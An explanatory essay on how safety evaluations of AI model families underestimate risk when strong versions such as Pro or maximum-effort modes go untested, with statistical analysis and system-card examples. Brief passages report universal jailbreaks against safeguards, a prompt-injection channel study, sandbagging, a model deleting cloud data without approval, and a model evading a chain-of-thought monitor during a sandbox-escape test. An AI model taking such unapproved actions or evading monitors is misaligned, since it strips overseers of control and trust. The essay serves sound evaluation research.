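# How leaving out the strongest versions of an AI model biases safety evaluations

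## Model families and what a safety evaluation tests

AI developers release language models in families, which are groups of models from the same generation of training that differ in size, price and how much computation they use to answer. Before a release, the developer usually tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publishes the results. Those results can understate the release's danger if the tests left out the strongest models in the family.

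OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, with a safety report, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that covered the standard model. At launch it also sold a stronger version, GPT-5.4 Pro, to developers and to subscribers on its Pro and Enterprise plans (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*). Parv Mahajan and a co-author looked for public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro and found none, as they report in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026).

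A version, or variant, of a model is a set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) together with a computation setting, the tools the model can use and the safeguards around it. A model family is every version that a developer builds from one generation of its models, including those that never leave the company. Two products with the same weights therefore count as two versions if one uses more computation or has looser filters. Developers often count more narrowly. *Model guidance*, OpenAI's documentation for programmers, treats "pro" as a mode in which any GPT-5.6 model can run, not as a separate model. The narrower count is sensible for programmers, but the broader one suits safety testing better because a person who means harm uses the whole system, not just the weights.

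### How versions differ

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and documented it at length, which makes it a convenient example. Newer families have followed, and a later edition of OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists pro mode and multi-agent work for GPT-6 as well. Versions can differ in eight ways.

- Size: GPT-5.6 comes as Sol, the flagship, and the smaller Terra and Luna. A million tokens (word fragments) of output cost $30, $15 and $6 respectively, according to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). On ExploitBench, where a model must turn known flaws in a JavaScript engine into progressively stronger attacks, Sol scored 73.5%, Terra 52.9% and Luna 33.2%.
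- Checkpoint: a saved state of a model's weights at one point in training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tested two pre-release checkpoints of Sol. A model can also change after release and keep its name, as the update report OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) illustrates.
- Task-specific tuning: further training on a narrow kind of work. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, is an example.
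- Reasoning effort: a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. GPT-5.6 has six levels, from "none" to "max".
- Parallel compute: running several reasoning attempts or agents at once and combining or selecting among their results. The "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 coordinates four agents by default. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) the Pro version is the standard thinking model with parallel compute; for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes pro mode more loosely, as "more model work" before a single answer.
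- Scaffold and tools: a scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. The effect can outweigh that of size. On BenchCAD, Luna scored 73.9% with a Python tool, against 70.6% for Sol without one.
- Safeguards: training to refuse, filters, and monitors that read the conversation. Sol and Terra have classifiers that watch the model's internal activity as it writes, and Luna does not. For testing, a developer may also make a helpful-only version, which it trains to comply instead of refusing. SecureBio had access to a "railfree" Sol that appears to be something of this sort.
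- Access: in OpenAI's work and coding products, users without a paid plan get Terra only, while Sol Pro in the chat product requires a Pro or Enterprise plan. Other versions stay inside the company. OpenAI staff worked with a pre-final Sol before the launch, and in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) the company gives GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that it held back to meet its safety standards.

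Effort and pro mode are independent settings, so three models, six effort levels and two modes give up to 36 combinations before anyone adds a tool or a second agent. The models in a family also change over time because OpenAI lets each tier advance on its own schedule. Its GPT-6 documentation, for example, covers both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Nobody could run every test on every combination, and many are plainly weaker than similar ones, so it matters most whether the tests included the strongest combinations.

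### From a score to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of how someone might cause severe harm and where they would get stuck. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes three common ways of testing against a threat model. A relative assessment compares the new model with one the developer has already judged safe enough, and consistently lower scores can be enough to judge the new model safe enough too. A bottleneck assessment tests for the skill that holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a rehearsal of the harmful task with and without the model, and the evaluators compare how often they succeed.

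The scores then meet a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two such levels. In biology a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. No exam measures either thing directly. OpenAI therefore picks tests close to the supposed bottlenecks and sets an indicative mark for each. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these:

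| Level | Test | Source of the mark | Mark | GPT-5.6 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 350 virology troubleshooting questions | 36 virologists, about the 80th percentile | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| High | 108 open questions on faulty lab protocols | 19 PhD scientists, 80th percentile | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
| High | 60 questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 84.1% (Terra, refusals counted as correct) |
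| High | 156 questions on unpublished protocols | 12 PhD scientists, 80th percentile | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |
| Critical | Predicting how well viral shells package | Expert guidance | 0.600 correlation | 0.529 (Sol) |
| Critical | Picking the one protein in five that binds | Survey of 20 experts and in-house judgement | 30% | Below the mark (Sol) |
| Critical | Designing DNA that binds a given protein | Survey of 20 experts and in-house judgement | 90% wins over an existing tool | Below the mark (Sol) |

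The family scored above three of the four High marks and none of the Critical ones. OpenAI treated all three models as High, as a precaution, and concluded that none needed treatment as Critical. Concluding that a model is below a capability threshold, as OpenAI did for Critical, is called a rule-out, and it involves a good deal of judgement. OpenAI calls the marks indicative, concedes that two of the High tests may no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, and says that further laboratory studies might change the High classification.

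To assess Sol's cybersecurity risk, OpenAI had it try to find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-defended software, in campaigns that ran for days with many parallel lines of investigation. Sol found credible memory-safety flaws and developed some partial exploits but no working end-to-end attack, so OpenAI placed it below Critical. OpenAI then ruled out Critical for Terra and Luna as well, because they are smaller and score lower on tests such as capture-the-flag hacking exercises. Sol's outcome was a proxy result, which evaluators measure on one version and use as evidence about another. This inference from a stronger model to weaker ones holds as long as the models' ranking on the easier tests also holds for the harder ability. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI also draws inferences from a weaker model to a stronger one, generally treating the standard model's safety results as "strong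 proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro.

A model's safeguards depend on how its capabilities are classified. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers' frameworks name the safeguards that a given capability requires, and others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A capability that the tests missed would distort either procedure. Models in the same family can also fall on different sides of a threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Testing only Sol would have produced no High result in that category.

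Developers publish all this in a system card, a report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. A typical recent one, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers training data, use inside the company, capability tests for each category of risk, threat models, and safeguards. Later members of a family may get a separate document, as GPT-6.1 Terra did in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so readers may need several reports to find out which versions a developer tested.

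### Coverage and elicitation

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could produce higher scores. Solving a problem shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may only have lacked time, a tool or the right instructions. On ExploitGym, another test of writing working exploits, Sol's success rate was 24.9% with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with six hours. Underestimating a model is less of a problem for a High classification, which a higher score would only support, than for a rule-out, which a higher score could overturn.

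Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to show its full ability. It includes distinguishing inability from refusal and from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. For example, on the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65% when OpenAI marked its refusals as wrong and 83.8% when it marked them as right. The expert mark is 80%, so the treatment of refusals alone decided whether the model scored above or below it. The higher figure may overstate the model's ability, since it might have got some of the refused questions wrong, but overstating ability is the safer error when the aim is to rule out a capability.

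Weak elicitation of this kind is a fault in testing a version that the evaluators had. A coverage gap is the set of versions that people can use but that a safety evaluation did not test. The gap can differ between tests in the same report. For instance, OpenAI ran its main biology and hacking tests on all three GPT-5.6 models, but it replayed past ChatGPT conversations only with Sol to forecast how often that model would produce disallowed content. An outsider can often find a coverage gap by comparing the versions on the price list with those in the results. Weak elicitation is harder to detect, since a low score looks much the same whether the model lacked the ability or the testers gave up early.

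The two problems overlap when versions share the same weights and differ only in what surrounds them. Reasoning effort, repeated attempts and scaffolds are product features that evaluators can also add themselves. A reader of the post by Mahajan and a co-author suggested roughly approximating GPT-5.4 Pro by asking the standard model the same question many times and having a model choose the best response. OpenAI's long hacking campaigns with Sol did something comparable, since their many parallel lines of investigation probably brought the test closer to the multi-agent product than a single run would have. Whether they brought it close enough has to be measured. When the weights differ, as with a larger model or a later checkpoint, extensive testing of the available version gives much weaker evidence about the missing one, so evaluators need the missing version.

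### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do for someone who gets it to cooperate. Risk also depends on who can reach the model and the safeguards that limit them. OpenAI measured part of this difference by using an automated search to find a universal jailbreak, which is a way around the safeguards that works for many forbidden requests. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark under the best jailbreak, about the same as the 83.6% it completed without one. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after repairs on none, although the model's capability had not changed.

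The zero applies only to that attack. Testers from the UK government's AI Security Institute had unusually detailed access to the safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of their work, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones. OpenAI also loosens certain restrictions for security professionals and biology organisations that it has vetted.

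An untested version may therefore be more capable than the tested one without being riskier, if its safeguards are tighter or few people can use it. Conversely, a less capable model can be riskier if it has weak safeguards and many users. In its account of how it manages risk from training to release, OpenAI says it reviews a model separately for research, use by its own staff and use by the public. At each stage, it checks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. That judgement depends on a capability figure, which for a version in the coverage gap comes from some other version.

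## How leaving out a version lowers the risk estimate

Safety evaluators may want to estimate the worst that anyone could do with any version of a model, or the average risk across all its users. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes a similar distinction between average performance, which takes a large sample to measure, and best-case performance, which is what a system can do with enough resources to get past incidental failures. If the riskiest version is missing from the evaluation, the worst-case estimate is too low. The estimate of average risk can be too low or too high, depending on which version is missing and how much people use it.

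### The worst case

Someone who wants to cause serious harm has every reason to pick the version that helps most, so the worst case depends on the riskiest version in the family. Let V be the set of versions that people can use, and let r(v) be the risk from version v, for example the chance that a determined attacker succeeds with its help. The target is

R = the maximum of r(v) over all versions v in V.

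If evaluators test only a smaller set of versions, T, their estimate is

R(T) = the maximum of r(v) over all versions v in T.

Suppose for now that each test measures r(v) without error. Every tested version belongs to V, so the estimate can never exceed the target. It is too low exactly when the evaluators tested none of the highest-risk versions, and the shortfall is the difference in risk between the riskiest version in V and the riskiest one tested.

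Among the GPT-5.6 models, Sol scored highest on ExploitBench at 73.5%, followed by Terra at 52.9%. An evaluator who left out both Terra and Luna would still report the correct maximum, but one who left out only Sol would report a maximum 20.6 points too low. Further work on Terra and Luna would not reveal the error.

The set V depends on the attacker, since a paying subscriber can often reach versions that a free user cannot. Evaluators sometimes test a version outside V on purpose, and the estimate can then be higher than the target. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a model without its safeguards because the result approximates what an attacker could do after getting around them.

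Evaluators need to find the maximum separately for each kind of risk. *DeepSight* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for safety testing, compares 14 models on nine kinds of risk, and no model ranked first for safety on more than two. Those models come from several families, and versions of one family may well rank more consistently. Even so, a version that poses little risk of hacking could still be the riskiest for deception.

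Attackers can also switch between versions. Two versions that each complete half the steps of an attack are much more dangerous together if they complete different halves. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect for 21 models on 16 benchmarks of coding, reasoning and other skills. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average, while a perfect choice of model for every question would have scored 88.8%. No real attacker could choose perfectly, and most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that studies how to route questions between models. The models also came from many developers, so their strengths probably differ more than those of versions in one family. Still, the result means that R, as defined above, can be somewhat too low, and that a version with a lower average score may add to the worst case.

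### Which version goes missing

If a family has four versions whose true risk scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the highest score is on average 1.03s above the mean and the second highest is 0.30s above it. Dropping the strongest version therefore lowers the estimate by 0.73s on average, whatever the mean is.

If the evaluators drop one of the four versions at random, they drop the strongest only a quarter of the time, and dropping any other doesn't change the estimate. A random omission therefore lowers the estimate by an average of a quarter of 0.73s, or 0.18s. This is also the difference between the expected highest of four draws, 1.03s, and the expected highest of three, for which the CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic* gives an exact value of 0.85s. With a standard deviation of 10 points,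 a random omission would lower the estimate by 1.8 points on average, and omitting the strongest version would lower it by 7.3 points.

The same calculation for families of other sizes gives:

| Versions in the family | Average cost of dropping one at random | Average cost of dropping the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 1.13s |
| 3 | 0.28s | 0.85s |
| 4 | 0.18s | 0.73s |
| 10 | 0.05s | 0.54s |

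In a large family, leaving out a random version barely lowers the estimate, but leaving out the strongest still lowers it substantially. Leaving out several strong versions lowers it further. If the two strongest of four are missing, the estimate falls by 1.33s, compared with 0.47s for two dropped at random. Developers do not draw versions from a normal distribution, and they usually build a Pro version to beat the standard one, so the example shows only how much the effect depends on why a version is missing.

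Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to go missing. The textbook account *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates Rubin's categories of missing data with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out, the lost measurements are "missing completely at random", because the loss has nothing to do with the objects. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone has recorded the surface, the data are "missing at random", because failures are unrelated to weight among objects on the same surface. If the scale fails more often for heavy objects, the data are "missing not at random", and the remaining weights are a biased sample.

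Omitted model versions tend to resemble the heavy objects, for several reasons that do not require anyone to hide anything.

- Cost: a stronger version usually costs more to run. Sol's output tokens cost five times as much as Luna's, and high reasoning effort or extra agents multiply the bill. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, Fowler and colleagues put the best single model at 40.8% for about $2.61 per task. Ten attempts by every model, with a perfect judge to pick out any success, would reach 74.2% for about $123 per task.
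- Late completion: a developer that keeps improving a model until shortly before release will have the least time to test the final version, which is often the best one.
- Novelty: existing tests may not work with a new mode, such as one that coordinates several agents, and testers may not yet know how to get the most out of it.
- Access: in their review of practice up to early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards in place. They suggest that the evaluators may have had little access to the versions without them.

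Some of these causes, such as price, are public. If price fully explained which versions went untested, the data might count as missing at random. Even then, the evaluators could estimate the missing results only if they had tested some similarly expensive versions.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a related problem in public tables of benchmark results, where researchers choose which datasets to report. Howe applied a standard method for estimating how strongly the decision to report a result depends on the result itself. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimated correlation between reporting and result reached its limit of plus or minus one, a sign that the data could not determine it. The usable estimates differed even in sign, with 0.87 for one pair of image datasets and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe attributes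 the failure to the lack of any known factor that affects whether a result is reported but not the result itself. Safety reports probably have the same weakness, so a reader cannot expect to work out a missing version's score from the published ones alone. Evaluators need to find out why the version is missing or check how much the conclusion would change under different assumptions about it. Statistical corrections also exist for some cases.

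### When a small difference matters

An attack often takes many steps, and small improvements at each step compound. Suppose that an attack needs ten steps in a row, that the outcomes are independent, and that one failure ends the attempt. A version that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. A 5-point gap on a test of single steps therefore corresponds to a 25-point gap in the success rate of the whole attack.

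The effect depends heavily on how often the two versions succeed at each step. If they succeed at 50% and 55% of steps, the full attack succeeds about 0.1% and 0.3% of the time, so both nearly always fail. The effect is also small if the attacker can notice a failed step and repeat it once. The two versions from the first example then succeed 90% and 98% of the time, so the weaker version is already dangerous enough that the stronger one adds little. The difference matters most when a single error ends the attack, for instance because it alerts the defenders or uses up a scarce material.

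Whether a shortfall affects a decision also depends on the capability threshold, c. Leaving out the top version changes the conclusion only if the estimate is below c and the true maximum is at or above it, so the shortfall must be at least as large as the gap between the estimate and c. On OpenAI's virology troubleshooting questions, Sol already scored far above the mark for High, so a stronger version would have changed nothing. On the prediction of how well viral shells package, Sol's correlation was only 0.071 below the mark for Critical, and an untested version that did slightly better could have reached it. OpenAI bases its decisions on more than one test, but a narrow gap on any of them makes the missing version more important.

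There is little direct data on how often the shortfall is large. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) provides a parallel in which a test condition is left out instead of a model version. It covers attacks in which someone plants malicious instructions where an AI agent will read them. The researchers delivered identical instructions through different channels, such as a tool's output or description, and subtracted the attack success rate on one standard channel from the rate on the worst channel. This is the same calculation as R minus R(T). Across 13 models, the average shortfall was 9.1 points, but the median was only 1.4 and the largest was 65.8, so a single model accounted for more than half of the total. With so few models, the average is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 21.1 points).

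If gaps between versions follow a similar pattern, most omissions will do little harm, but a few will do serious harm. An evaluator who checked several omitted versions and found small differences would then have only weak evidence that the next one was safe to skip.

### The average across users

For some questions, the worst case is the wrong measure. For example, a developer that wants to predict how often its products will give ordinary users disallowed content needs an average over all versions, weighted by how much people use each one.

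Let A be the usage-weighted average risk of the tested versions, and let one omitted version have risk r and a share w of all use. The true average is (1 − w)A + wr. An evaluator who reports A is therefore off by

A − [(1 − w)A + wr] = w(A − r).

The risk estimate is too low if the omitted version is riskier than the tested ones, and too high if it is safer. Suppose the tested versions give a disallowed answer to 2% of a certain kind of request, and the omitted version handles 10% of those requests. If the omitted version gives a disallowed answer 5% of the time, the true average is 2.3%, so the 2% estimate is 0.3 percentage points too low. If its rate is 0.5%, the true average is 1.85% and the estimate is 0.15 points too high.

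Survey researchers face the same problem with people they fail to reach. The US Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* warns that its American Community Survey may give an inaccurate picture if the people or homes it misses differ from those it includes. If they do not differ, missing them does not bias the average, no matter how many are missed.

A version with little use has a limited effect on the average risk but can still determine the worst case. For example, a Pro version with 1% of all use can shift the average by at most one percentage point, even if its rate is 100% and every other version's is zero. Leaving out smaller models can also make the average too low, because those with weaker safeguards sometimes produce more harmful content than the strongest version. A developer that tested only its flagship could then underestimate the average risk while getting the maximum for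 hacking right.

### Why the highest measured score tends to be too high

Errors in real tests have the opposite effect and bias the maximum upward. A version can get the highest score because it is strong or because it was lucky with the questions, so the highest score usually includes some luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average fall short of its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

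In their simplest example, three options have equal true values, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. This is again the average of the highest of three normal draws, but here the spread comes from measurement error rather than real differences between versions.

The bias shrinks as the true values move apart, because measurement error is then less likely to determine which option scores highest. The second column below shows the bias in units of the standard deviation of the measurement error. Its values come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced incorrect figures in the original paper. The other two columns apply the same assumptions to a missing version.

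| Distance between neighbouring versions | Highest score minus that version's true value | Highest score minus the family's true maximum | The same, with the strongest version untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.56 |
| 1 | +0.54 | +0.22 | −0.80 |
| 2 | +0.21 | +0.05 | −1.95 |
| 3 | +0.07 | +0.01 | −2.99 |

The highest score overstates the family's true maximum by less than it overstates the winning version's true score, because the version with the highest score is sometimes not the best one. The last column combines the two biases. Measurement error is the larger bias when the versions are nearly equal, the two cancel when each version is about 0.4 standard deviations of the error better than the next, and the omission is larger beyond that. On a test of 108 questions with scores near 50%, the standard deviation of the error is 4.8 points, so the biases cancel at a gap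 of about 2 points. If the gaps are larger than that, leaving out the strongest version makes the estimate too low on balance. In practice the biases probably cancel at a smaller gap, since versions that answer the same questions share some of their measurement error.

Measured overstatements are mostly modest. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined public leaderboards for 14 benchmarks and estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. They also checked for the effect more directly by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Without a correction, the top score was off by an average of 2.38 points.

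Short tests make the problem worse. In an experiment in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026), researchers chose the best of eight configurations by their scores on 64 questions. The winner's score was 3.09 points above its true accuracy, but its true accuracy was 0.44 points below that of the best configuration, so the score overstated the true maximum by about 2.65 points. The bias can also grow when evaluators take a separate maximum for each question, as Fowler and colleagues did when they compared 21 models. On BigCodeBench, a coding test, they first estimated that choosing the best model for each question would score 53.6%, then lowered this to 49.1% after correcting for luck. The average difference over all 16 benchmarks was only 0.6 points.

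This upward bias won't reliably make up for a missing version. The overstatement is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so a test four times as long halves it, but the shortfall from the omission doesn't shrink. A longer test that leaves out the same version therefore gives a more precise estimate that is still too low, and the narrower error bars may make it look more trustworthy than it is.

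### When an omission is harmless

Leaving out a version does not affect the worst-case estimate if the evaluators tested another version that is at least as risky for the same threat. OpenAI relied on this argument when it ruled out Critical hacking ability for Terra and Luna based on its work with Sol. The argument is strongest when the way the versions work shows which is riskier. For example, a version with fewer tools and tighter safeguards, but otherwise identical to the tested one, gives an attacker little that the tested one does not. The argument is weaker when the versions have different weights, because evaluators then need other tests to rank them by risk. In both cases, the argument has to hold for each risk separately, and the omitted version must not be able to complete steps at which the tested one fails.

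Evaluators can also cover many versions at once by testing one that is more dangerous than any they release. If a version without safeguards, given plenty of computation and good tools, shows no dangerous ability, then versions with safeguards and fewer resources are unlikely to be a problem. Bowen and colleagues add that even such tests give only a lower bound on risk.

Leaving out a version can also lower the risk estimate without changing any decision. This happens when the estimate would stay below the threshold even with the missing version included, or when a tested version has already crossed the threshold and the developer applies the resulting safeguards to the whole family. If the developer instead sets safeguards model by model, a High result for one version does not protect users of another. A family that has crossed one threshold may also be close to the next, and testing the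 strongest version then matters again.

A version that the public can't use adds nothing to the risk of public misuse. But if the company's staff use it, it belongs in V for any assessment of internal risks. Unauthorized people could also get it by stealing its weights.

Leaving out a version has little effect on the usage-weighted average if w(A − r) is small, either because few people use the version or because it is about as risky as the others. A developer can look up the version's share of use.

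The remaining conditions all depend on the risk of a version nobody has measured, so to apply them, evaluators need an upper limit on how much riskier that version could be, not just a best guess. They could base this limit on past differences between standard and Pro versions if developers had measured enough of them on the same kind of task. There are no past measurements for a new kind of mode, so evaluators will usually have to test it unless the margin to the threshold is very wide.

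## Versions that spend more computation on an answer

A developer can get better answers from the same weights by letting the model reason for longer, running several attempts and choosing one, or having several agents work together. The gains vary widely between tasks, depending on whether the model can ever solve the task and whether there is a way to recognise a correct answer.

### Longer reasoning

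A reasoning model writes working notes, called a chain of thought, before it answers. During training, it learns to use these notes to try different strategies and catch its own mistakes. A higher effort setting lets it do more of both.

Small gains at each step can compound, as they do in a many-step attack. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) tested models on 129 problems in genetics and biomedicine. Each problem supplies messy simulated data and a short question, and the model has to work out the analysis itself. The median problem has six points at which a plausible wrong choice ruins the result, and only a correct final answer earns credit. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 4% of the problems at its lowest effort and about 28% at its highest. If the six choices were independent and equally hard, an increase in accuracy on each choice from 58% to 81% would produce that difference.

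The table gives the pass rate of each GPT-5.6 model, with the average number of tokens per attempt in brackets.

| Effort | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% (1,000) | 1.0% (900) | 3.7% (1,400) |
| Low | 2.3% (3,600) | 6.5% (5,500) | 14.4% (5,600) |
| Medium | 4.7% (15,600) | 13.6% (15,900) | 22.5% (14,400) |
| High | 8.0% (32,300) | 16.2% (22,200) | 24.4% (19,500) |
| Extra high | 10.8% (53,100) | 18.8% (31,100) | 26.8% (25,700) |
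| Max | 16.5% (118,200) | 23.3% (54,300) | 28.7% (33,200) |

An evaluator who ran Sol only at low effort would report half the score that the same weights can reach. That 14.3-point shortfall is larger than the 12.2-point gap between Sol and Luna at max effort. The models' ranking also depends on the effort setting, since Luna at max beats Sol at low, and Terra at max beats Sol at medium.

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that it plots scores against reasoning effort instead of giving single scores. A single score can mislead readers who don't know which effort setting produced it. For example, OpenAI's launch announcement listed GeneBench-Pro scores of 28.7% for Sol and 23.3% for Terra, which match their results at max effort, but 10.8% for Luna, which matches its result one level lower. Luna therefore appeared to trail the older GPT-5.5, at 12.0%, although Luna scored 16.5% at max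 effort.

A curve can also show whether a score is still rising at the highest setting. Each doubling of tokens adds about 4 to 6 points to Sol's score across the whole range, including the step from extra high to max. Sol's scores seem to level off above medium effort because the upper settings use similar numbers of tokens. The scores are uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the slope is rough, but it doesn't suggest that Sol had reached its limit. Luna's largest gain came at the last step.

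In the GPT-5.5 system card, the UK AI Security Institute said that scores also kept rising in much longer runs, up to its limits of 50 and 100 million tokens. At Sol's output price of $30 per million tokens, 100 million tokens would cost at most $3,000, and many attackers could afford to spend more.

Sometimes a model's score stays flat as effort increases because the test is too easy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort tested, so the test cannot measure any benefit from further reasoning. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. It also built a version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. According to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39.0% on that version, which leaves plenty of room for more effort to raise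 the score.

Cost is a weak reason to skip the highest setting on a test the size of GeneBench-Pro. Ten attempts by Sol at all 129 problems, at max effort, would cost about $1,300 in output tokens. Cost is a stronger reason when the test is a hacking campaign that runs for days.

Effort can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. In simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, were more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects this is partly due to Sol's persistence at the highest effort levels. For some threats, though, lower effort is riskier. In one test, OpenAI secretly instructed Astra to break out of a restricted environment while doing ordinary coding tasks. At low effort, Astra was better at evading a monitor that read only its chain of thought, apparently because longer reasoning gave it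 more chances to mention the plan. An evaluator who tested only max effort would have underestimated that risk.

### Several attempts and a selector

Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2 and k = 8, the chance of at least one success is 83%. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the model completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card. Ten attempts give only a loose estimate of p, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%, so the chance of at least one success in eight further attempts could be anywhere from 18% to nearly 100%. Sol completed the same attack in 7 of 10 attempts. If that is its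 true success rate, it has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and putting a benchmark's average score into it overstates the gain because some tasks are much harder than others. If a model solves half of the tasks with p = 0.4 and can never solve the other half, its average is still 20%. Eight attempts would then solve 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall, instead of the 83% that the formula gives for the average. Any spread in difficulty has this effect to some degree, since extra attempts add little to tasks that the model nearly always solves and nothing to those it never solves.

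Allowing more attempts can make a large difference on SRE-Bench, where a model must work out a program's logic without its source code. OpenAI reports that Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same chance of solving every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. The two scores would fit a model that solves 69% of the tasks about four times in five and never solves the rest, although other mixtures would fit too. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% in one attempt to 99.2% within four, so it could solve almost every task.

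Those figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A product that gives the user one answer also needs a selector, a procedure that picks an answer from the attempts. If the selector picks a correct answer with probability s whenever there is one, the overall chance of success is

s × [1 − (1 − p)^k].

With p = 0.2, k = 8 and s = 0.6, this comes to 50%. A selector that picks at random succeeds 20% of the time, the same as a single attempt, so the extra computation is wasted.

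A simple way to choose among a model's attempts is to take the most common answer. This works well when wrong answers differ from one another, because the correct answer can then win with a minority of the votes, but badly when many attempts make the same mistake. On a yes-or-no question, a vote over nine independent attempts raises accuracy to 73% if the model is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to 27% if the model is right 40% of the time.

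Another option is to have a model judge the attempts, but the judge may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them. The best way to choose is to test each result directly. A computer can run an exploit and check whether it takes control of the target, so an attacker can keep trying until one works. Testing a change to a laboratory procedure may take days of physical work, and a mistake wastes materials. Extra attempts therefore probably help more with hacking than with laboratory biology.

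Even in hacking, being able to check the final result doesn't show which leads to follow. In OpenAI's long campaigns against well-defended software, automated verifiers could confirm a working attack, but Sol still had to choose which crashes to pursue. OpenAI concluded that the main bottleneck was this kind of judgement, not the breadth of the search. More parallel attempts of the same kind would therefore probably have added little.

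Fowler and colleagues estimate that a perfect selector would remove 82% of errors by choosing among both models and repeated runs, compared with 54% by choosing among models alone. A real selector would remove fewer errors.

### Measured gains from pro mode

Li and Ho also ran the Pro version of each GPT-5.6 model on the 129 GeneBench-Pro problems. The scores are averages over ten attempts per problem for the standard versions and five for the Pro versions, so they estimate how often a single answer is correct. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the share of problems that the standard version solved at least once in about ten attempts.

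| Model | Standard, max effort | Pro | Gain in points | Solved at least once by standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 16.5% (11.6–21.7) | 23.6% (17.2–30.2) | 7.1 | 35.7% |
| Terra | 23.3% (17.8–29.2) | 28.5% (21.7–35.7) | 5.2 | 50.4% |
| Sol | 28.7% (22.5–35.1) | 31.5% (24.3–38.9) | 2.8 | 54.3% |

The intervals overlap, but the uncertainty about each gain is smaller than they suggest because both versions were tested on the same problems. In earlier generations, the pro version also scored higher than the standard one, by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, 7.4 for GPT-5.4 and 8.5 for GPT-5.5. All six comparisons showed a gain, which would be unlikely if pro mode had no effect. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16.3%, nearly double the standard version's 8.9%, and Mahajan and a co-author found no public safety tests for it.

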